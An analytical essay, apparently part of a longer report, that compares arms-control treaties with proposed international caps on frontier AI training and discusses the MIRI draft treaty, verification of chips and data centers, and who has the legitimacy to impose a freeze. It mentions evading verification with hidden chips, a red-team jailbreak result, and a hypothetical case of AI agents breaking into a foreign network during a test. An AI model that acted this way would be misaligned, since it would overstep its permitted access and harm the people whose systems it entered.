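The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is a closer match, because it bans the weapons for everyone and closely regulates private industry. It sorts chemicals into three schedules. The first contains nerve agents such as sarin and other chemicals with almost no peaceful use. The third contains chemicals such as phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War and is now used in large quantities to make plastics. Companies that handle more than a set amount must report it, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition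 of Chemical Weapons visit about 240 plants in a typical year. Plant managers can shield trade secrets unrelated to the inspection. A treaty on AI could similarly grade training runs by size, requiring reports above one threshold and inspections above a higher one.

The American chemical industry lobbied the Senate to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention, partly because the treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that stay out. By July 2023 the parties had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared. But Syria joined in 2013 and went on using sarin and chlorine against its own people. When investigators blamed the Syrian government for some of the attacks, Russia ended their mandate with a veto in the UN Security Council.

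The CWC also lets any party demand an inspection at short notice anywhere in another party's territory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how governments could check compliance with rules on large-scale AI, notes that nobody has carried out one of these "challenge inspections". Governments may fear that an inspection would find nothing and clear a country that was cheating, or that the accused country would demand an inspection in return. The drafters of an AI treaty should therefore rely on routine visits that no government has to request.

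### How long it takes

Treaties between a few governments have generally taken effect much faster than those open to the whole world.

| Treaty | Formal talks or first draft | Signed | In force | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | November 1921 | February 1922 | August 1923 | 21 months |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 5 years |
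| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 4½ years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 17 years |
| INF Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | 6½ years |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | January 1994 | September 1996 | Not in force | Nearly 33 years so far |
| New START | Spring 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | Under 2 years |

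The negotiators of the Partial Test Ban spent most of their five years arguing over inspections. The United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites in the Soviet Union to tell small underground nuclear tests from earthquakes. In early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year, and the Soviet Union was offering three. The two governments and Britain then gave up on banning underground tests and banned only tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which they could detect from a distance. They then finished the text in Moscow in less than two weeks. The treaty needed only their three ratifications, so it took effect two months after they signed it.

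The compromise ended most radioactive fallout, though France and China did not join and kept testing in the atmosphere. But it did little to slow the development of weapons, because the United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground and continued them for nearly three more decades. An AI treaty could easily do as little to slow AI development if the parties banned what satellites can see, such as enormous new data centers, but did not restrict research inside existing ones.

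The Chemical Weapons Convention took much longer to negotiate because dozens of governments had to agree on the lists of chemicals and the rules for inspecting factories. It then needed 65 ratifications to enter into force.

The Comprehensive Test Ban would also cover underground tests, but it cannot take effect until 44 listed states ratify it. The negotiators listed the states that had nuclear reactors and took part in the talks, so that the ban would bind every country capable of making a bomb. Nine of the 44 ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and India objected during the talks to being listed. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted to be on the same footing as the United States.

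The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has been of some use even though it has not taken effect. A preparatory organisation in Vienna already runs about 300 monitoring stations to detect nuclear explosions, and between 1999 and 2025 North Korea was the only country to announce a nuclear test. Governments could likewise start counting AI chips and data centers before a treaty takes effect, or before they have agreed on what to forbid.

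The time these treaties took would be a severe problem for a compute cap. At Epoch AI's estimated rate of one halving every eight months, a developer could achieve the same ability after five years of talks with

1 / 2^(60/8) ≈ 1/180

of the original computing power. Negotiators who agreed on a number in the first year would have to throw it away before the treaty took effect. A deal between Washington and Beijing alone might take two years instead of five, though the Americans and Russians who negotiated New START so quickly were building on decades of earlier agreements. The United States and China have no such history of limiting weapons together.

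### How treaties end

Most of these treaties let a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The party makes that judgment for itself and usually has to give three or six months' notice.

The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles since 1972. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. He said the treaty made it harder for the government to protect Americans from missile attacks by terrorists or "rogue" states. Moscow had warned years earlier that such a step would justify leaving START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Russia stayed in START and agreed to further cuts, but it abandoned START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several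 warheads. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented new nuclear weapons as Russia's response to the American withdrawal.

The United States gave notice in February 2019 that it would leave the INF Treaty, citing a Russian cruise missile that it said violated the treaty, and left that August. American officials also complained that China, which the treaty did not bind, had built a large force of missiles of the kind it banned. An AI agreement between a few countries would face the same complaint as soon as an outsider began to catch up.

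North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving the NPT, then suspended the decision before the notice period ended. It announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, citing American hostility and an IAEA resolution, and tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. The United States and many other governments still do not accept the withdrawal as valid, but their objection has not limited North Korea's arsenal.

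A treaty shouldn't necessarily be hard to leave. No state has withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, but the Soviet Union stayed in and cheated, which was worse for everyone else than an open departure because they had no warning. In December 1934, Japan gave two years' notice that it would end the Washington Naval Treaty. It had already built some ships over the limits, but the notice gave other navies time to plan before Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, in 1937.

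Finke surveyed eight treaties and treaty regimes and found that none specifies criteria for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. Arms control has rarely needed such criteria, since nobody expects nuclear weapons to become safe. A pause on frontier AI would need them, because many of its supporters want development to resume once researchers know how to control the systems.

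### The expiry of New START

New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed each to carry out 18 inspections a year in the other's territory, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

Verification stopped years before the limits did. The United States and Russia halted inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them, The Republic reported. In February 2023, Putin suspended Russia's participation over American support for Ukraine, though Russia promised to respect the limits. Russia stopped sending data on its forces, and the United States then did the same, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

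New START allowed only one extension of up to five years, which Russia and the United States used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the treaty's main limits for another year after it expired. The United States did not respond, and the treaty ended on 5 February 2026. Trump called it a badly negotiated deal that was being "grossly violated" and said he wanted a new treaty instead, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nuclear Treaty's End Jolts Arms Control Debate* (2026).

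*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. When the six months were up, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (Kommersant, 2026) quoted a source as saying that there was no dialogue at all.

Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, at the first summit of the three countries' leaders. They promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but announced no limits, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. Trump wants China in any new treaty. China has more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, and has long said that those two must make deep cuts first. On AI, the United States would be the country asked to give up a lead, and it might ignore the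 request much as it ignored Putin's offer.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The best argument for comparing frontier AI to nuclear weapons is that both need something scarce. A bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few countries can make. The largest training runs require many thousands of advanced chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can supply. The chips sit in data centers that use as much electricity as a city and are visible in satellite images. Inspectors could count the chips and track them from the factory, roughly as the IAEA tracks uranium.

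Mauricio Baker relied on this similarity in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). He concluded that, with enough preparation, the problems of verifying an agreement on AI training would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors had managed. That preparation would be substantial, since engineers would need to develop secure ways to check what chips are doing without exposing private data, and governments would need to set up an initial inspection system that they could expand in a crisis.

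*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of checks, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat several at once. Some use security features inside the chips or monitoring devices attached to them, and others depend on people, including whistleblowers. The Soviet germ programme is a good argument for the human layers, since a defector revealed it when the Biological Weapons Convention had no means to detect it. But many of the technical devices do not exist yet or have never faced a serious attempt to defeat them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars to get around the checks.

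Fear could also help governments agree to limits, as it did in 1963. Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher, and he signed the Partial Test Ban less than a year later. Finke makes the big assumption that governments negotiating over AI would take the danger about as seriously. Amodei puts the chance of AI going very badly at one in four, which is not far from Kennedy's figure, but he runs a company and can't commit the United States to anything. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", which expresses a different fear, that of losing the race.

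Treaties can bind private companies through national laws, as the CWC does with the companies that make most of the world's chemicals. A handful of AI developers should be easier to inspect than thousands of chemical plants. AI companies' political influence is a bigger obstacle than their private ownership. Chemical manufacturers supported the CWC because it banned weapons they did not want to sell, but a cap on training would restrict the product that AI companies' future depends on.

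Trained AI models are harder to eliminate than missiles because they can be copied. Inspectors under the INF Treaty could watch a crew destroy an SS-20 missile and confirm that it was gone. A trained model is a set of files, and nobody can prove that its owner has deleted every copy. A treaty could still prevent the training of new models, but it could not reliably get rid of a dangerous one that already exists. This favours agreeing on limits early, although that is also when governments have the least evidence that they need them.

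The amount of plutonium in a simple bomb depends on physics and has changed little since 1945, so inspectors can use the same figure for decades. A compute cap would have to keep falling, and each reduction would cover smaller data centers, until inspectors were checking universities and ordinary businesses. Chip controls might therefore work for several years rather than permanently.

Civilian use makes verification even harder. The IAEA can leave a reactor running because its inspectors can check for diversion by looking for missing nuclear material. A data center can switch from answering customers' questions to training a forbidden model without any chips going missing. Inspectors would have to know what the chips are computing, which companies and governments want to keep secret.

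Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that an agreement needs enough transparency to reveal cheating, but that this much transparency may also reveal how to attack the state being inspected. If no level of transparency satisfies both concerns, there will be no deal. Negotiators have sometimes managed to satisfy both. Under New START, the Russians could cover the warheads on a missile to hide their design, provided that American inspectors could still count them. An equivalent for AI would let inspectors measure the size of a training run without seeing the model or its data. Much of the technical work on verification aims to make this possible.

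Other scholars doubt that governments should try for broad limits. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the literature on military AI and finds that researchers who recognise how hard it is to verify software tend to favour limits on specific, well-defined capabilities, such as a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons. That ban could prevent a terrible accident, but it would not restrict frontier development.

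War on the Rocks (2026) argues more generally against arms control for AI because the great powers have little interest in new treaties after New START, cheating would be hard to detect, and uncertainty about AI's military value makes governments reluctant to accept any constraint. The article recommends confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to share information and avoid misunderstandings. The classic example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which Barack Obama used in October 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election.

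The article is probably right about what the United States and China would accept today. Its argument from uncertainty is less convincing, because uncertainty can also make a limit attractive to a government that fears coming second. The signatories of the Washington Naval Treaty capped their battleships without knowing how much aircraft would soon matter. Governments also don't have to choose between confidence-building measures and binding limits. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the hotline in June 1963, about six weeks before they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

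## Draft treaties on frontier AI and the talks between governments

So far, the draft treaties that would cap frontier AI have come from researchers and campaigners. The American and Chinese governments have agreed to hold a dialogue and to alert each other to serious incidents, but neither promise limits what their companies may build.

The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released it in November 2025, and the published version appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. MIRI is a Berkeley group that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence. The text's fifteen articles propose a deal between the United States and China that other countries would join later.

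### What the MIRI draft would forbid

Under Article I, members must not develop superintelligence, must prevent anyone in their territory from doing so, and must not permit work that materially advances toward it. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Inspectors could not safely test for that, so members must presume that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A company could not defend itself by arguing that its model was only a chatbot.

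The limits depend on the amount of computation:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors, monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10^23 | Forbidden |

The draft's limits are low. California's SB 53 imposes its main duties only above 10^26 operations, a hundred times the draft's ceiling of 10^24. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that ceiling. Under the draft, people could keep using those models, but nobody could train a new one of that size. The draft limits further training separately because the files of many older models are already public. Governments can't recall those files, but they can try to stop anyone from substantially improving the models.

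Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They set the training ceiling low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and because they expect better methods to get more capability from each operation.

A developer planning a training run in the monitored range would have to give the treaty's technical body its training code, its data and an estimate of the computation. It could use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors from both countries would have to be present at the data center and approve the run in writing, and either country's inspectors could refuse. Anthropic would therefore need a Chinese inspector's written approval to train a model far smaller than its current ones. The draft forbids inspectors to take data away, but that would not prevent them from remembering what they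 had read.

### Finding the chips and checking what they do

Inspectors cannot enforce a training limit without knowing where the chips are. Article V gives each member 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and bring it into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely.

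The draft sets the figure at 16 chips because a cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations but two years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate hidden data centers with as few as 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult to find. At the same efficiency, 1,000 hidden chips could reach the forbidden 10^24 in about 12 days, so a government willing to deceive inspectors could break the limit with a facility that other countries might never find.

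Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to tell permitted work, such as answering customers' questions, from forbidden training. The MIRI draft combines several checks:

- Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras watch the site.
- Instruments measure the chips' power use, heat and network traffic.
- The operator declares what the chips have been doing, and the technical body has some of that work run again to see whether the declaration was true.
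- Slow cables between the chips make large-scale training impractical, since with the methods of 2025 training requires chips to exchange much more data than answering questions does.

If these checks can't provide enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off. Security features built into the chips might eventually let inspectors work remotely, but the draft cites an estimate that good ones would take two to five years to develop. Until then, verification would depend on people on site.

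Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data center. They could monitor TSMC and the two or three companies that dominate the market for the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips. TSMC is based in Taiwan, whose disputed status would complicate its joining the treaty. Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA, though it does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the draft suggests a similar arrangement for chips.

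The draft is less convincing about the use of existing models. In August 2025 its drafters thought that those models were not obviously capable of doing much to advance superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. They warned that monitoring would get harder as models improved, and models have improved a great deal since then. If inspectors also had to check whether a permitted model was designing a better one, they would need to know what users were asking it to do, which is far more intrusive than measuring network traffic.

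### How a fixed threshold loses its effect

The MIRI draft assumes the rate of progress that Epoch AI estimated in 2024, at which the necessary computation falls to a third every year. If that continued, the number of years until 10^22 operations could do what 10^24 do today would be

t = log(10^24 / 10^22) / log 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

After a little over four years, a developer could match a model trained at the limit above which training is now forbidden, using a training run that needs no permission. Sixteen H100s could complete that run in about a week.

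Progress also comes in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven on its own. The estimate describes past progress, and the rate could rise if AI systems help find better methods.

To slow this erosion, Article VIII would restrict research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, methods that spread training across many small sites, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. The technical body would decide which work governments must monitor and which they must ban. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis would remain unrestricted. If the restrictions slowed improvement to a factor of 1.5 a year, the thresholds would erode as much in about 11 years as they otherwise would in four.

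Such a ban would be harder to verify than a limit on chips. The draft proposes interviews with researchers, records of where they work, and auditors inside organisations that used to develop AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of them critical to frontier development. But around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a few of them could work on a new method in secret with ordinary hardware.

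In the United States, a ban on publishing research would also raise a free speech question that the Supreme Court has never settled. American law treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret even if a private person discovers it. In 1979 the government went to court to stop a publication from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

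### Enforcement, outsiders and withdrawal

An Executive Council would run the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. It would decide by consensus, so either country could block any change. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately, whereas a Montreal-style vote would take a year or more. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The council could amend the treaty without the consent of the treaty's other members, so France or India could join and later be bound by an amendment it had opposed.

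The need for consensus also weakens the inspections. A country that suspected another of hiding a data center could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the council would have to approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto a visit to its own territory. The draft partly compensates by giving both countries everything the technical body learns and letting them use satellites and other intelligence to check on each other. It provides no neutral way to settle any disagreement that remains.

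If only a few countries join the treaty and pause, the others have time to catch up. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pact between only those two countries might gain a couple of years. Members would therefore normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to outsiders. Access to monitored chips would give outsiders a reason to join.

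Article XII allows members to take "Protective Actions" against anyone who tries to build superintelligence despite the treaty. Except in an emergency, they should begin with measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. After that they could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data center, and other members would promise not to retaliate. The draft classes these actions as self-defence under the UN Charter. But the Charter refers to self-defence against an armed attack, and few governments would accept that a training run is one. A country outside the treaty would not have consented to such actions. Military threats would also do little to deter the United States or China, whose cheating would matter most.

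A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. Other members could still take Protective Actions against it after it left. These terms are harsher than those of any arms control treaty the draft cites, and they would make it very hard to persuade a president or a Senate to accept the treaty. But they address the danger that a country would use its notice period to prepare for a forbidden training run.

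Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up useful AI, end the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and cause losses for companies and investors. They also acknowledge that it would give governments tools that an authoritarian ruler could misuse, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

### An earlier compute cap

Andrea Miotti of the AI company Conjecture had proposed a simpler treaty two years earlier. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) caps computation at the same 10^24 operations and requires safeguards, such as outside audits, from 10^21. It also bans human-level AI and superintelligence, however much computation they need.

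Miotti's ceiling applies to the "possession and use" of AI systems as well as their development. Read literally, it would outlaw every existing model trained with more than 10^24 operations, including most well-known chatbots. The MIRI draft would allow those models to keep running, so voters seem much more likely to accept that draft.

The earlier treaty also leaves most enforcement for later. Governments would report their large concentrations of chips, test emergency plans for halting a training run, and hold a conference in Geneva at least once a year to review the ceiling. They would promise to negotiate in good faith over independent inspections and a new agency to verify compliance. In 1968, nuclear states made a similar promise to negotiate disarmament, and the Marshall Islands failed to get any court to enforce it.

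### When should the limits end?

Under most proposals, the cap would be relaxed one day, because a permanent one would forgo whatever good more capable AI might do. Miotti would let the new agency lift the cap once it had "compelling evidence" that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The halt in the MIRI draft could last decades. The draft's suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions include years of success in solving alignment problems (making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend), agreement that the methods work for superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse.

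Finke examines how to turn such hopes into a rule. He imagines that the NATO countries and China have agreed on a compute cap, and asks what condition they should set for raising it. He argues that the condition should track the real danger, even when companies with a lot of money at stake try to satisfy it only on paper. Governments should be able to tell when it has been met, and it should leave them enough freedom that they don't prefer to cheat. Ideally, a similar condition would also have worked in an earlier treaty. Finke ranks tracking the danger first and the freedom of governments second.

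These aims conflict. A fixed date for lifting the cap is easy to verify but doesn't depend on whether AI has become safer, and companies could spend the final year preparing to resume. Governments could wait for a period without serious AI incidents. One public database lists 370 incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. But someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose, and a period without incidents while models are capped is weak evidence about more powerful ones. A council of experts could weigh all of this, though governments might disagree with its view of the risks.

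Technical tests can mislead even though they sound more objective, as an example from Finke shows. Researchers had people spend 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers, and no tester succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Governments that had raised a cap after the first result would have been relying on protections that people could break.

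Finke therefore recommends that the agreement run for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the parties could not agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

What happens in a deadlock is therefore very important. Under Finke's plan, a government that wanted to resume development could apparently refuse both the conditions and the extension, and the cap would expire. Under the MIRI draft, a government that wanted to keep the cap could veto any increase indefinitely. The United States and China would each have to guess whether they would want to resume development or keep the cap five years later.

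| | Miotti | MIRI draft | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training ceiling | 10^24 operations | 10^24 operations | A compute cap, level left open |
| Existing models above the ceiling | Forbidden | Allowed, with little further training | Probably allowed |
| Who could relax the limit | A new international agency | The United States and China together | The parties, on conditions a new organisation proposes |
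| If there is no agreement to relax it | The limit stays | The limit stays | The agreement can end after five years |

Finke himself points out that a cap on computation alone would not pause AI progress in the meantime, because better data and methods would keep improving the models developers could still train.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

Governments are still far from negotiating such a treaty. When Trump and Xi met at the White House in September 2026, they agreed on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

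Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in New York on 10 November that the new dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two governments to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. But he said they should have "no illusions" about their differences.

The incident channel could still be valuable. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese network during a test, Washington could use it to tell Beijing that it had not ordered the attack. But a government can report an incident without having to prevent the next one, and exchanging good practices does not oblige anyone to follow them.

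The summit in Shenzhen on 19 November added an understanding between Trump and Xi on military decisions, but neither leader is known to have put it in writing. Its scope is unclear even from Bessent's account. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A ship that automatically shoots down incoming missiles might break the first rule but not the second.

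Neither side had explained by 28 November how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Nothing the two governments have announced appears to be legally binding, and none of it would limit AI training. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Congress could make part of the Shenzhen understanding binding on the US military by passing a law, without a treaty. Senator Mark Kelly introduced a bill in June to preserve human responsibility for military decisions, but Congress has not passed it. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth has meanwhile announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*).

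MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty describes how such talks might lead to a binding limit. The two countries would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and track their own chips. They would then open secure channels between senior officials and notify each other before large training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits and jointly test ways to verify them. The incident channel belongs to the second step. Notice of training runs would do much more than the channel to prepare for a cap, but neither government has announced that it will give it.

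### What the governments, companies and campaigners want

The Trump administration sees American leadership in AI as a form of protection. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese models were behind the AI-based attacks people were seeing, and that the best defence was for American labs to "continue at the frontier". On that view, a cap would make the country less safe. But Trump is open to some regulation. According to Frudd, he said after Shenzhen that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". The MIRI draft would very probably not meet those conditions.

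China's leaders speak more favorably of international rules, but none of Xi's reported statements proposes a cap on training. A cap would have some benefits for China. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and a common ceiling well below the frontier would remove much of that advantage. The MIRI draft would also make approval the default for chip sales between members, whereas Washington is tightening its restrictions on sales to China. In return China would have to admit American inspectors to its data centers and hold back an industry it is spending heavily to build. Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few of the Nvidia chips they were allowed to buy, because China was trying to develop its own. As that effort succeeds, access to American chips will matter less to Beijing.

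Some company leaders say they would like to slow down but cannot do it alone. Finke reports that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favored a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. A treaty would in principle solve their problem by restraining their competitors too. But the proposals that Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, later took to the Security Council did not include a cap, and a company can sincerely want a slower race without wanting inspectors to approve its next model. Finke suggests that companies could help by turning their own rules for releasing a model into sufficient conditions for raising a cap.

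Campaigners for a halt think the possible loss is too great to accept. MIRI considers catastrophe the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, but the case for its treaty does not depend on that estimate. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, because governments impose strict controls on nuclear plants for much smaller risks. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of the researchers who answered saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperformed humans at every task. People who reject those estimates might still support a halt because they fear mass unemployment or a war over who controls the technology.

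The most serious objection to a halt, apart from its cost, is that governments would have to monitor computers and researchers for decades. Scher and colleagues answer that without a treaty a handful of people could control superintelligence, which would be a worse concentration of power. That answer is persuasive if superintelligence is close and somebody could control it, but if it is far off, the surveillance would begin long before the danger. The campaigners reply that nobody can tell how close it is, and that waiting makes a treaty harder to verify because chips will spread and governments may build secret data centers.

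## By what right each forum would decide

Whether the United States and China capped AI training or let it continue, they would be deciding how much risk and benefit billions of other people get from it, and most of the people affected would have no say.

Political theorists call the right to make such decisions legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish two senses of the word. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it actually has that right. For example, the public might believe that a judge has the right to order a freeze on AI development when the judge has no such right.

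People have a reason to follow a legitimate institution's rules even when they dislike them. OpenAI would need such a reason to obey a training cap that its engineers thought too low. Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution can be legitimate without being fully just, because people disagree about what justice requires and would never support a common institution if it had to be fully just first.

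Several grounds can support a claim to decide:

| Ground | The claim | Who relies on it most |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Those bound by the decision agreed to be bound | Parties to treaties |
| Election | Voters chose the decision-makers and can remove them | Legislatures, presidents, most state attorneys general |
| Fair procedure | The decision-makers heard both sides and gave reasons | Courts |
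| Expertise | The decision-makers understand the subject best | Scientific panels, AI companies |
| Protection of rights | Some harms are wrong even if a majority approves | Courts, UN human rights bodies |
| Good results | The institution solves a problem that others cannot | All of them |

In *The Legitimacy of International Governance* (1999), Bodansky expected legitimacy to become a central issue in environmental law as decisions moved from national governments to international bodies. Consent can be a weak basis for such bodies' authority, as when a party to the Montreal Protocol has to apply an adjustment it voted against. It would be weaker still under an AI treaty, because the parties would have to revise a compute cap often. Bodansky's later chapter *Legitimacy* considers democracy, participation and transparency, and expertise and effectiveness as other bases for legitimacy.

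### Fuller's spider web

Courts' right to decide rests mainly on fair procedure. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that courts are distinctive in how people take part in their decisions. People present evidence and reasoned arguments, and the judge's decision must stand up to reason. Voters and traders don't have to defend their choices in this way. A task is therefore unsuitable for a court if the people it affects can't argue about it meaningfully.

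Fuller called such tasks "polycentric", meaning many-centred. One of his examples was a collection of paintings that a wealthy woman had left to two museums "in equal shares". How much a museum wants the Cézanne depends on whether it is getting the Renoir, so the lawyers have no single issue to argue about. He also imagined courts setting every price in an economy. A higher price for aluminium would change the demand for steel, plastics and wood, and a rise of four cents might affect different people from a rise of three. Fuller compared this to a spider web, where a pull on one strand changes the tension in all the others. Doubling the pull doesn't just double each tension, because a weak strand may snap.

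A freeze on frontier AI fits this description well. If a judge froze frontier development at five companies, their customers might turn to rivals and their researchers might leave. Chinese developers would gain time, other firms could buy the unused chips, and scientists would wait longer for better tools. Setting the limit slightly higher would change who gained and who lost. Few of those affected could appear in a San Francisco courtroom, and they would not know in advance which version of the order to argue against.

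Fuller thought that most lawsuits have some polycentric elements. Suppose a court finds a railway negligent for not building an underpass at one crossing. If the other crossings are similar, the ruling could push the railway to build underpasses along the whole line, and blasting accidents might kill more people than the underpasses saved. The important question is how far such effects dominate a case. They matter little in LASST's suit, which only asks OpenAI to stay out of other people's computers, but they dominate the request for a freeze.

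Lon Fuller saw direction by a manager and contract as the two suitable ways to handle a heavily polycentric problem. For AI, a regulator could set and revise a limit, or the companies or governments could negotiate one.

### Chayes's defence of ambitious judges

Two years before Fuller's essay appeared, another Harvard professor, Abram Chayes, argued in *The Role of the Judge in Public Law Litigation* (1976) that American judges were already handling disputes of this sort. In the traditional lawsuit, two parties argue about something that has already happened, and the court's work ends when the loser compensates the winner. Chayes described a newer kind of case, such as those over segregated schools and prison conditions, in which many parties took part and the remedy governed future conduct. The judge helped negotiate the remedy and then supervised it, sometimes with outside experts.

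Chayes's account answers part of Fuller's objection. A judge can refuse to proceed until missing parties join, ask public officials for their views, and appoint a guardian to speak for an interest that nobody represents. In an AI case, the judge could appoint someone to argue for patients who might benefit from better models. Poor or unorganised people may still go unheard, but Chayes doubted they would do better before a government agency or a local board.

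He did not claim that this always worked. He thought that courts had done reasonably well at making states redraw unequal electoral districts, but that the results of school desegregation were "at best mixed", and he expected some attempts to run state institutions to fail. He also accepted that there was a powerful argument for letting Congress balance values that have no common measure.

That argument is especially strong against a court-ordered AI freeze. The judges Chayes described were mostly correcting how officials carried out existing policies on schools, prisons and hospitals. No government policy limits how capable an AI model may be, so a judge ordering a freeze would have to make one. Chayes shows that a court can manage a complicated order, which would help if a judge had to supervise safer hacking tests at OpenAI, but he gives much less support to a judge choosing the country's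 AI policy.

### May judges act because legislators have not?

Tamlyn Hunt turned to the courts after spending two years working with Hawaii's legislators on bills to create an Office of AI Safety and to require precautions before harm occurs. The bills failed early, he wrote in Scientific American. His experience fits Chayes's view that judicial power had grown largely because other institutions failed to respond to groups with considerable political energy.

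Buchanan and Keohane use "duty dumping" to describe the mistake of assuming that an institution has a duty to act just because it has the means and nobody else is acting. They were writing about international bodies, but the point applies equally to a judge in San Francisco. Inaction can also be deliberate, since a bill may die because legislators opposed it rather than because they ran out of time. California's legislature did consider catastrophic risk before choosing the disclosure rules in SB 53.

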